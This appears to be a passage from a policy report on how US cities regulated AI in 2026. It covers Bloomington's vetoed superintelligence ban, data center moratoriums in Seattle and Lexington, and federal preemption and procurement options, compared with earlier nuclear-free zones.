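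A measure can be ridiculed and still be useful, and New Zealand's first nuclear-free declarations also seemed trivial. Ridicule also brings attention, which the sponsors wanted, and within two weeks of the vote the story had reached Russian and Chinese readers. But a measure meant to send a message works only if people understand it correctly. Sputnik told its readers that an American city had outlawed AI altogether, a much broader ban than the one that passed. Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it more carefully, as a preventive public safety measure.

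The federal government had made the confusion more likely. An executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Someone who knew the term from a federal announcement could reasonably assume that Bloomington had banned chatbots and spam filters. The order did not change what the ordinance covered, because the ordinance had its own definition, but a business owner who saw only a headline would not know that. Rollo had to spend much of November explaining what he did not want to ban.

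### The mayor's veto

The clerk gave Thomson the ordinance on November 9, and she had until 5:13 p.m. on November 19 to sign it or return it with a veto message. That afternoon she announced that she would not sign it, according to WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026). Under Indiana law, an ordinance that the mayor leaves unsigned past the deadline counts as vetoed. Sputnik wrongly reported that the ban would automatically become law.

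Thomson acknowledged that AI systems carry risks, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026). Askins (2026) gives the fullest account of her objections in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*. She worried about the effect on the local economy, doubted that the city had the legal authority, and asked how it could enforce the ban without monitoring private digital activity.

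Thomson said the city was working hard to attract innovative businesses and that AI already contributed to research, medicine and education. She warned against "unnecessary barriers" that might discourage people from investing in Bloomington. Rollo had tried to answer this concern the night before, at the start of a council meeting. He said the target was "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU". He praised the university's approach to AI as centered on people, with human oversight and an emphasis on ethical use.

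Rollo was right about what the ordinance was meant to cover. No local company is known to be building superintelligence, so the ban would not have stopped any existing work, whereas the Cambridge act would have stopped work at Draper. But investors respond to what they think a law might mean, and firms in Eugene, Oregon, did so when they objected to a loosely worded nuclear-free zone. Thomson's objection is most persuasive as a point about uncertainty, because a founder choosing between Bloomington and Indianapolis might not pay a lawyer to find out whether a self-improving program is autonomous enough to be illegal.

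Legal authority was a difficult question even before considering federal law, because Indiana tightly restricts its cities' powers. Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do* describes limits on the city's power to set a minimum wage, require affordable housing in new developments or raise an income tax for its buses. When Bloomington tried to annex neighboring land, legislators voided the plan by adding a last-minute section to the state budget. They could void an AI ordinance just as quickly, even if a court would have upheld it.

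Thomson's third objection, about surveillance, depends on whom the city would pursue. If a company openly sold access to a superintelligence, the city would learn of it from the news and would not need to inspect anyone's computer. But detecting a system that people could download and run privately would require the kind of monitoring she feared. The council could hardly have dismissed that concern, since it had banned automated license plate readers only a month earlier, as reported in Indiana Daily Student's *Bloomington City Council bans Flock, all automated license plate reader technology* (2026). It could have met much of her objection by limiting the ban to companies that offer such systems commercially and ruling out searches of private devices.

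After the veto, Rollo told Askins that superintelligence was "a deadly risk for everyone" and that time was short, but that he was optimistic about working with the mayor on a version she might sign.

The council could instead override the veto with six of its nine votes. It seemed to have them, since seven members had voted for the ordinance. The two absent members, Sydney Zulich and Kate Rosenbarger, had presumably supported the June resolution, which passed unanimously with nine votes. But voting for a ban that the mayor might still stop is easier than overriding her, particularly after two weeks of jokes. It is unclear whether the council attempted an override at its next regular meeting, on December 2. Indiana law treats a vetoed ordinance as defeated unless the council overrides the veto at its first meeting after the mayor's deadline, so without six votes Rollo would have to introduce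 a new one.

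## Seattle and other cities, 2026: pauses on new data centers

Bloomington's council voted against a machine that nobody had built, while hundreds of other local governments spent 2026 restricting data centers that developers wanted to start building immediately. Data centers house the computers that run AI models and most other online services, and because they occupy land, cities can usually regulate them through zoning. On June 9, 2026, Seattle's council voted 9–0 to stop taking applications for large data centers for a year. Like most data center moratoriums, Seattle's was officially about electricity, water and noise, although many who campaigned for it also disliked AI.

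### The proposals that alarmed Seattle

In April 2026, The Seattle Times reported that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about building five large data centers. Their combined maximum demand would have been 369 megawatts, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. That is about a third of the city's average demand. *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* (Sundberg, 2026) reported that in late May residents still didn't know exactly where the buildings would go, because City Light had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies.

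Local activists had been organizing since the previous fall, when the climate group 350 Seattle, the activist group Troublemakers and the local Democratic Socialists of America began holding public forums on AI. A network called Washington AI Resistance grew out of the forums and supported state bills on AI and data centers, most of which failed. One organizer told the progressive news site Common Dreams, whose reporter belonged to the network, that state legislators had failed to protect residents and that activists now had to "fight community by community". More than 50 organizations, including the teachers' union, endorsed a pause.

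The council received more than 98,000 emails. More than 50 people, including some Amazon employees, testified on the day of the vote, and none spoke in favor of data centers, according to GeekWire's *This is Seattle's position on AI*.

By then, two of the four companies had dropped their plans. Equinix and Prologis were still considering three sites, one of them in neighboring Tukwila, where Seattle's zoning doesn't apply. The moratorium could therefore have stopped at most two of the original five projects.

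### How the pause works

A moratorium is a temporary zoning rule, and zoning is part of the police power. Moratoriums are useful because permanent rules take months to write, and announcing stricter ones in advance gives developers a reason to file applications before they take effect. The City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026) therefore bars the city from accepting, processing or approving applications for any data center with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts).

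Mayor Katie Wilson's office had earlier been working with the council on a threshold of 10 megawatts, according to the office's *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers* (2026). The higher limit leaves more room for the smaller data centers that the ordinance's main sponsor, Eddie Lin, wanted to protect. Lin said that those in the city served 911 call centers, hospitals and cancer research.

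Washington State law lets a city impose such a pause without a prior hearing if it holds one within 60 days. The pause can last six months, or up to a year if the city adopts a work plan for studies. Seattle adopted a work plan and chose a year. The council can renew the pause for six months at a time if it holds a hearing and makes new findings before each renewal. If the council does nothing, the pause will end in June 2027 and the old rules will apply again.

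Very long pauses are also harder to defend under the federal Constitution. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but suggested that courts should be skeptical of any halt longer than a year. Huron County, Michigan, has adopted a three-year moratorium, according to Kiowa County Press' *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows*, so it may face more skepticism than Seattle.

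Seattle's work plan gave each department a deadline. City Light had until July 1, 2026, to propose rates that would keep data centers from raising other customers' bills, and the water utility had until October 30 to do the same for water. The building department must propose zoning rules by January 2027 so that the council can act by March. The city's environment office has until February to draft a list of benefits that developers might provide, such as affordable housing or heat for nearby buildings. A companion resolution ordered studies of the effects on the power grid, jobs and public health.

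Without Seattle's pause, developers would have had months to file under the old rules while the city did its studies. At least one company, Digital Realty, seems to have seen the value of filing early. It applied 11 days before the vote to build a six-story data center downtown. The Seattle Times' opinion article *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) nonetheless dismissed the pause as symbolic politics with real costs.

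Washington law generally judges a complete building application by the rules in force when the developer filed it. Many other states protect a developer only after the city has issued a permit and the developer has spent substantial money relying on it. *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026) reports that Digital Realty's project and a nine-story one south of downtown can both go ahead. Together they would add nearly 100 megawatts of demand, more than a quarter of what the five original proposals would have used. In October, 350 Seattle was asking the city to slow the downtown project with a longer environmental review.

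The exemption for existing sites could matter even more. Each of the roughly 30 data centers already in Seattle may expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes. If all did, they would add about 600 megavolt-amperes, well above the 369 megawatts that caused the alarm. Most sites probably lack the space or the customers to grow that much.

At the hearing on July 15, residents again strongly opposed new AI data centers. The city was considering whether to extend the pause, write permanent rules or ban new AI data centers, according to KIRO 7's *'Ban data centers entirely'* (2026). Nearby cities, including Burien and Federal Way, had passed similar moratoriums by early July, according to Josie's *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

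### Lexington's size limit

Lexington, Kentucky, passed its own moratorium on the same day as Seattle, also unanimously. The data center company DartPoints had bought a former Lexmark site there and planned an expansion that might raise its power use from 20–30 megawatts to 70, according to The Lexington Times.

The city's planners had been discussing a permanent limit since April. The Lexington Times' *The AI policy, the Pope, and the data-center ban nobody mentioned* (2026), a column drafted with AI assistance from meeting transcripts, describes their proposal. Data centers under 50,000 square feet could open in two kinds of business and industrial zone if the city granted a permit for the site. Larger ones would be banned throughout the county, which shares a government with the city. The draft also kept data centers at least 1,000 feet from protected farmland, partly because their noise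 might affect the area's horse farms.

On July 30 the planning commission made the draft stricter. *Lexington planners add more restrictions for data centers* (Snyder, 2026) reported that the commission lowered the size limit to 40,000 square feet, capped capacity at 25 megawatts and set a noise limit of 30 decibels, about as loud as a whisper. The capacity cap closed a gap in the size limit, since a company can fit more computing power into a small building by using denser equipment. Several commissioners complained that the council had given them too little time.

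The council does not appear to have adopted this draft. In October it extended the moratorium by a year, to October 31, 2027, according to the City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* (2026). It also voted to remove "computer and data processing centers" from the main uses allowed in several zones, and asked the planning commission to consider a special data center zone instead. Lexington's code prohibits any use not listed for a zone, so new data centers could remain illegal in those zones after the moratorium ends.

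Groton, Connecticut, went further, pausing data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banning those over 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*. Limits like these would keep out the huge sites where companies train frontier AI, even though they don't mention AI.

### How many places have acted

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties have a moratorium or ban on data centers, according to the best recent figure, from KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (October 7, 2026). That is a little over 1 percent of the almost 39,000 such local governments in the United States.

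Other counts vary widely because they measure different things. In the spring, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* listed 69 jurisdictions, using a tracker run by Interconnected Capital. About 50 of those had a temporary ban in force, four more had permanent ones, and the rest included places with proposed or expired measures. In August, the National League of Cities listed 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, but Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) noted that the list was far from complete. Researchers at Georgia Tech had found almost 40 in Georgia alone.

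The same month, the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited the news site Heatmap's count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers. That count could include ordinary zoning limits as well as pauses. The highest total comes from GatherGov, a company that searches the meeting records of more than 9,000 local governments. Its *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) counted 632 jurisdictions that had paused construction by September 10. GatherGov's method should catch small towns that news reports miss, but the company has a commercial reason to publish a large number, and an automated search may count some measures that never passed.

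The National League of Cities found only three permanent bans, in Marshall County, Indiana; Monterey Park, California; and St. Charles, Missouri. Most local measures are pauses while officials write standards, according to E&E News' *Coming to a county near you*. Some councils, including Cheyenne's in Wyoming, have refused even a pause.

These measures have still spread much faster than nuclear-free zones, which took most of a decade to reach about 160. More than 300 bans and moratoriums passed between 2023 and June 2026, the great majority of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Residents can object to a data center proposed for a specific site, and their council has the power to stop it, whereas few towns in the 1980s had a proposed weapons plant to oppose.

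### Electricity and water, or AI itself?

The findings in Seattle's ordinance cover the power grid, water supply, customers' bills, air pollution, noise and heat. They mention AI only once, as a growing industry that may need more data centers, and do not mention dangerous models. The ordinance applies to any large data center, whatever its computers are used for, so a company could train an AI model in a smaller building, but a large one used only to store photographs would be illegal.

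Lexington's mayor, Linda Gorton, gave similar reasons, saying that data centers "do not produce many jobs" and could raise residents' utility costs (James, 2026, *Lexington council places moratorium on data centers, passes city budget*). A week before the vote, officials told a council committee that 324 city employees had enrolled in training for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so the city was hardly rejecting AI. But Emma Curtis, the council member who sponsored the city's AI policy, told the committee that AI had more potential for "collective harm than collective good".

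In Seattle, too, political statements went further than the legislation. Council member Debora Juarez, who sponsored the companion resolution, called the vote "Seattle's position on AI and data centers" and said she would halt both entirely if she could. But in May she had said the council probably wouldn't want businesses to think it was uninterested in AI, and the council's press release quotes her as saying the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers".

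The campaigners were more consistent. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle told Common Dreams that people see data centers as "the bridge to AI" and have had few other ways to say no to it. Witnesses talked about water and power, but also about layoffs, surveillance and their distrust of large technology companies. On the day of the vote, the network released a "People's AI Bill of Rights" that proposed a fee to offset tax revenue lost to automation, a ban on facial recognition in consumer goods, and civil and criminal liability for chief executives whose products harm people.

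Most of these concerns are about what AI companies are doing now, and they overlap only slightly with Bloomington's fear that an AI might escape human control. Bloomington's council wanted restrictions to last until there was a guarantee against human extinction, while Seattle's pause will end once the city has rules on electricity, water and land use, or when its time limit runs out. A company that pays for its own power and keeps the noise down might then get a permit to run any model.

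The Seattle moratorium is therefore a stand on how AI companies use local land and utilities, and many of its supporters also see it as a protest against the industry. Counting it, or the hundreds of similar measures, as local votes against frontier AI would be misleading. The focus on land and utilities may help in court, though, just as stated economic reasons saved California's reactor moratorium.

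### Whether the pauses slow AI

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and halted an estimated $64 billion in planned investment.

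These figures are weaker evidence about the effect of moratoriums than they seem. "Blocked or delayed" covers both canceled projects and those that lost a few months. Opponents also use lawsuits, petitions and ordinary zoning hearings, so many of the disruptions may have had nothing to do with a moratorium. But the totals also leave out projects that companies never proposed because of a moratorium. The value of disrupted projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, even though moratoriums were spreading quickly.

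Nobody appears to have published the share of planned computing capacity that local measures have stopped. The dollar figures are a poor substitute because developers often announce projects they may never build, and some propose the same project in several places before choosing one.

Companies may also build elsewhere. Joe Nguyen, who heads Seattle's chamber of commerce, told Axios (2026) that restrictions would not meaningfully reduce energy demand because projects could move. An analyst quoted by S&P Global said that broad moratoriums can push developers toward places with more predictable rules. Both arguments are plausible, particularly for training AI models, which a company can do far from its customers. But neither Nguyen nor the analyst identified a project that had moved, and no study seems to have traced where cancelled projects went.

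Seattle's moratorium probably had almost no direct effect on the development of the most capable models, because the city was never a major location for frontier AI. Amazon and Microsoft are based in the region, but neither runs a data center inside the city. Amazon's are concentrated in Oregon, and Microsoft's Washington sites are in Quincy, a small town with cheap hydroelectric power. The companies interested in Seattle mostly rent space to other businesses. *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Digital Realty said its downtown project was "not an AI data center".

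Hundreds of moratoriums together could matter more. Data center moratoriums still cover a small part of the country, but they have spread as communities copied one another. The Massachusetts court thought it too hypothetical that other cities would copy Cambridge's nerve agent ban in this way. For now, the moratoriums are more likely to raise costs and slow construction, because developers have to learn each community's rules and lobby hundreds of separate councils.

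Seattle also owns its electric utility, City Light, which gives it influence that most cities lack. City Light serves some neighboring cities, and the council planned to have it charge large data centers a separate rate. That rate could affect the site in Tukwila, where the moratorium did not apply. Kobe similarly used its control of a port to keep out American warships without authority over the US Navy.

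### Who can overrule a city

States can usually change what their cities may do with land, and they have begun to use that power both to limit and to protect local control over data centers. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* describes states beginning to override local preferences or create new ways of deciding where data centers go. Virginia now requires developers to assess noise and water use at proposed sites, and a Maryland bill would establish siting standards. South Dakota instead barred the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers, according to MultiState.

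A statewide moratorium also prevents cities from approving data centers they want. New York became the first state to impose one, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). A Georgia bill would bar local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud More Moratoriums on Data Centers* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a pause on data centers of 20 megawatts or more.

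Washington State may act next. On November 30, 2026, Governor Bob Ferguson promised the "most comprehensive data center regulations" in the country, including limits on passing costs to other electricity customers and an end to nondisclosure agreements with public agencies. He did not support a statewide moratorium, though environmental justice groups want a three-year one (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). A similar bill failed earlier in the year after heavy lobbying by Amazon and Microsoft. The sponsors have not finished the new bill, which could either set a minimum standard that cities can strengthen or replace city rules with weaker ones.

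At a White House event in the summer of 2026, President Trump urged local officials to accept data centers and said that if he were a mayor with the chance to get a big one, he "would absolutely want it". The federal government can also avoid some local opposition by allowing data centers on federal land, where city zoning has much less force. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to make such land available.

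## Which of these measures a city could apply to frontier AI

A city that objects to data centers can change its zoning, but zoning is little help to a city worried about the AI models themselves. The nuclear-free zones offer four other tools: declarations, activity bans, contract and investment rules, and transport and notice rules. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), declarations and contract rules would be the easiest to defend in court. An activity ban would have better legal prospects than Oakland's nuclear ban did, because Congress has passed nothing on AI like the Atomic Energy Act. But it would protect residents less than Cambridge's nerve agent ban did.

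### Declarations

A resolution does not regulate anyone, so a court has little reason to strike one down, whatever laws Congress later passes on AI. Bloomington's council passed its June 2026 resolution on artificial general intelligence without any legal dispute.

The nuclear freeze is a better guide than the nuclear-free zones because it gave Congress something to vote on. Cities that oppose superintelligence now also have a federal bill to endorse, which Senator Bernie Sanders announced on September 3, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to favor an outright ban. The bill would direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, which no city could do. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to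 *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Bloomington passed its resolution three months too early to mention the bill. A city that wants to influence Washington should probably name a specific bill in its resolution, because that makes it harder for a member of Congress to respond with vague sympathy. The city should also check its facts, since a resolution can only persuade.

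### Activity bans and federal law

Oakland lost partly because the Atomic Energy Act reserves nuclear safety to the federal government. No federal statute does the same for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on November 29 that the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. These attempts matter to cities too, because courts treat city ordinances like state laws when deciding whether federal law overrides them.

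President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money and told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order does not mention cities, but a state that could lose a grant would have a reason to overrule a city.

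The order offers limited protection for rules on data centers and government purchasing. It directed White House advisers to propose a federal law that would displace conflicting state AI laws, but not otherwise lawful state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress, and don't stop the task force from suing over a data center or purchasing rule. The purchasing exception also refers to "State government procurement", so a city could not be sure that it was covered.

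An executive order cannot repeal a state or local law, a point Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made repeatedly. The administration therefore has to win in court or persuade Congress.

The first lawsuit ended without a ruling on the order's theory. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law against bias in software that helps make decisions about jobs, mortgages and college admissions. The Justice Department (2026) announced on April 24 that it had joined the suit. According to the law firm Proskauer, this appeared to be the department's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. Another firm, Barnes & Thornburg, explained that the department relied on the Equal Protection Clause in its own complaint and accused Colorado of compelling discrimination by race and sex. The department could not use that argument against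 a ban on superintelligence.

Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still used it as an example in July when it proposed a policy statement on AI (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The federal government does not appear to have sued any city over an AI law.

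Under the FTC's proposed statement, federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The proposal resembles the Department of Transportation's ruling against Oakland's cargo rules, which the judge cited. But Congress had passed a statute specifying which local cargo rules federal law would override. The FTC would be relying on a general ban on deceptive business practices, and a city that forbids a company to deploy a superintelligence is not requiring it to deceive anyone.

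### What Congress might pass

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would exempt general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and state procurement. The bill probably would not block a ban like Bloomington's, which covered distributing and deploying a system.

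An earlier House draft, from June 2026, threatened activity bans more. It would have stopped states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Under it, a city could not have adopted an AI version of the Cambridge referendum, which would have banned weapons research.

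A Senate draft that September most closely resembled the Atomic Energy Act. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If a federal agency decided which models were safe to release, a city that banned one as unsafe would be contradicting the agency, as Oakland did over reactors. The city would then need a different reason, such as protecting its electricity supply, just as California saved its reactor moratorium by giving an economic reason.

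Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves its chances there. Someone would still have to decide whether a local ban is more protective than a federal testing rule or just different from it.

Even the Sanders bill could displace a local ban with the same goal. The Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's restrictions on trade with Burma because they interfered with the president's control over sanctions, even though Congress shared the state's aim. A flat federal ban would leave officials less discretion for a city to interfere with. But a new Department of Artificial Intelligence might want to decide which violations to pursue, and a company could argue that city fines interfered with those decisions. Congress could avoid the dispute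 by expressly allowing local bans.

A federal AI safety law that ended local bans might still leave injured people a remedy. *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance* explains that the Atomic Energy Act did so for radiation injuries. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages for such injuries under Oklahoma law, because the Act provided no federal remedy and Congress had assumed that state remedies would be available. If an AI law worked the same way, states could make AI companies pay for harm even where the states could not regulate to prevent it. Bloomington could not do this itself, because Indiana does not let cities write the law that governs private lawsuits.

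### Defense and local danger

The Oakland judge struck down the ban on weapons work under the Constitution's war powers, so that part of his ruling did not need a statute. The Justice Department already describes AI in terms that would support such an argument. In June 2026 it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP and other groups over gas turbines that power xAI's data center in Mississippi, arguing that the data center was "critical to the economy" and to the US military (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). In October it filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). A city that tried to close the data center should expect a lawsuit, given how far the government has gone over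 a power plant's permits.

A ban is much safer legally in a city without such a facility. The New York appeals judges who blocked the Staten Island vote asked whether a local law completely frustrated a federal purpose and impaired the efficiency of defense agencies. A ban on a technology that doesn't exist can't yet do either. That could change if the military came to depend on the technology. The Navy has a large research center at Crane, about 25 miles southwest of Bloomington, and its contractors might want to use an advanced system in the city. An exemption for the federal government, like Chicago's, would remove the most obvious conflict, but not every dispute about contractors.

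A judge who followed the Massachusetts ruling on nerve agents would require "hard evidence of conflict" with federal law, and a company would currently struggle to find any. The president's December 2025 order declares a policy of American dominance in AI, but it is not a statute, and the Massachusetts court looked at what Congress had tried to achieve.

The city would have more trouble showing that its ban protected anyone. Cambridge moved a hazard away from people who lived within several hundred feet of it. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it would threaten Bloomington just as much from a computer in California as from one in the city. A court applying the lenient Massachusetts test, which required only a conceivable ground, might still uphold the ban. Justice Lynch, who dissented because he thought Cambridge's evidence was too thin, would almost certainly have rejected it.

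Cities can more easily justify banning uses of AI that harm people locally. Since 2021, Portland, Oregon, has banned private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public. This activity ban is much easier to defend than Bloomington's because the harm happens in a particular shop, where an inspector can find the camera.

### Free speech and interstate commerce

In the Colorado case, xAI argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) described the suit as part of an emerging conflict over developers' free speech rights. Colorado's rewrite of the law left the question open. The argument is strongest against a ban on research or on publishing a model's code, where it resembles the academic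 freedom objection in Cambridge. It is weaker against a ban on running a system that acts on its own.

The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 gives a city some support. It upheld a federal law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it shut down in the United States, because Congress was concerned about data collection by a foreign adversary and not about what users said. A city could similarly argue that it objected to what a superintelligence might do, regardless of what it wrote. But Congress was protecting national security, a federal responsibility, and had gathered evidence about an existing app.

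Interstate commerce is probably a smaller obstacle than the executive order implies when it says that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to strike down a law merely for changing how out-of-state companies did business. A ban on superintelligence would treat local and outside companies alike, so a challenger would have to show that its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighed its local benefit. That could still be a serious argument against Bloomington. An online service can only estimate a user's location from an internet address, so blocking a single city would be awkward, and the ban would bring the city little benefit.

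### State limits on cities

A state legislature can end a local ban without any of these arguments. Indiana's home rule law resolves doubts about a city's power in the city's favor, but it denies cities some powers, including the power to regulate conduct that a state agency already regulates. If Indiana gave an agency authority over advanced AI, Bloomington would probably lose whatever power it now has to regulate it.

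The Indiana legislature has taken a power away from Bloomington before. In 2014 a local group began working with the city to phase out plastic shopping bags. In January 2016 a legislator introduced a bill to forbid local ordinances restricting the bags, and the legislature had passed it by March, according to Bloom Magazine. The bill applied to every local government in Indiana, including those that had never wanted such an ordinance.

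The state is less free to single out one city. In 2020, the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that a budget provision blocking Bloomington's annexation plan was an unconstitutional special law because it applied only to Bloomington. The legislature would therefore have to pass a statewide law to block local AI bans, which might be broad enough to cover other AI rules too.

In 2025, Montana passed the first "right to compute" law. It requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes, including a city's, to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is one of the hardest legal tests to meet. The law counts stopping nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, so a Montana town could restrict a data center's noise much more easily than it could restrict the AI models run there.

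### Contracts and investments

Most American cities with an AI policy regulate only their own use of the technology. Liu (2026) reviewed 24 local policies in *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI* and found only one that targeted private parties, a New York City law on automated hiring tools. Seven of the 24 listed uses that the city prohibits. San José, for example, prohibits emotion analysis, social scoring and manipulating people's behavior.

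Long Beach, California, went further by naming products its staff may not use, including the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the meeting assistants Otter.ai and Read AI. It cited "serious concerns of transparency, data privacy and security". The nearest nuclear precedent is Takoma Park's list of weapons producers, but Takoma Park refuses a company's products because of its weapons business, even if the product itself is sound. Long Beach's concern is what the products might do with city data. A court would see little difference between its list and one that any careful customer might keep.

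Several cities have banned particular surveillance tools. In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to bar its own agencies from using facial recognition. Bloomington's council voted 7–0 on October 14, 2026, to stop city agencies from using automated license plate readers. The ordinance also restricts their searches of data that other agencies or companies collect (Askins 2026, *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers*). Cameras that remain legal cannot identify faces unless the council passes another ordinance.

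The license plate ban followed months of protest. About 700 people demonstrated in January, many of them worried that federal immigration authorities were using the data. The ban is a better model for local AI policy than the superintelligence ban the council passed three weeks later. The city was already using the technology, residents could explain how it might hurt them, and the council could stop the city's use without policing anyone else's computers.

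Berkeley has been more cautious about AI than it was about weapons. Its nuclear-free law restricts the city's contracts and investments, but *The Berkeley Rule*, a resolution that council members Bartlett and Tregub (2026) proposed in March, only encourages staff to consider ten principles, such as protecting civil liberties and being transparent. A council committee had asked for parts of it to be "less prescriptive". The sponsors wanted to show companies what sort of AI Berkeley hoped to buy while avoiding federal preemption. The resolution is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but a company could ignore all ten principles and still win a contract.

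A city could instead refuse to buy anything, even an ordinary chatbot, from a company that was trying to build superintelligence. The market participant doctrine would help against a Commerce Clause challenge. A challenge based on *Gould* is the greater risk, because the Supreme Court rejected a state boycott in that case that punished violations of federal labor law. That objection is weaker for frontier AI than it was for nuclear weapons because no federal agency currently has comparable authority over frontier AI, but it would become stronger if Congress created a federal regulator without protecting local purchasing. The FRONTIER Act's exception for state procurement should help, but cities would want the final text to mention them explicitly. A city would also have to follow its state's competitive bidding rules.

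The rule would be hard to apply because software suppliers build other companies' models into their products. Takoma Park's library staff could see that Hewlett-Packard made their new computers, but a city that buys a program for writing police reports may not know which model it uses, and the supplier can switch models overnight. Marin County's departments evaded their nuclear rule by buying through distributors, and an AI rule that covered only direct purchases would have the same gap. A city barred from buying from OpenAI could still buy Microsoft's Copilot, which has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Closing the gap would exclude much ordinary office software, so the council would probably have to grant waivers constantly.

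A boycott would also cost the companies very little. If 164 cities, the number of nuclear-free zones in 1989, each withheld $500,000 a year, the total would be $82 million. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion by July. The boycott would take about 0.08 percent of that. The $500,000 is only an illustration, and is far more than a place like Garrett Park could spend on AI.

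Cities might have more influence by setting terms for the AI they buy than by refusing to buy it. San José founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to share policy templates and advice among public agencies. *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* (Macasero) reports that the coalition now has more than 3,000 members from at least 900 agencies, some of them abroad. If all 900 agencies withheld $500,000 each in spending, the AI companies would lose less than half a percent of their revenue. But if those agencies required every supplier to name the model in its product and report serious failures, many suppliers would find it easier to comply everywhere than to negotiate with each agency.

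The coalition's templates already include a fact sheet on which vendors describe their AI systems. San José is turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit that expects to raise some of its money from private sponsors. If the sponsors include AI vendors, the nonprofit may be reluctant to recommend terms those vendors dislike. Nuclear Free America, which compiled the zones' list of weapons producers, had no such conflict.

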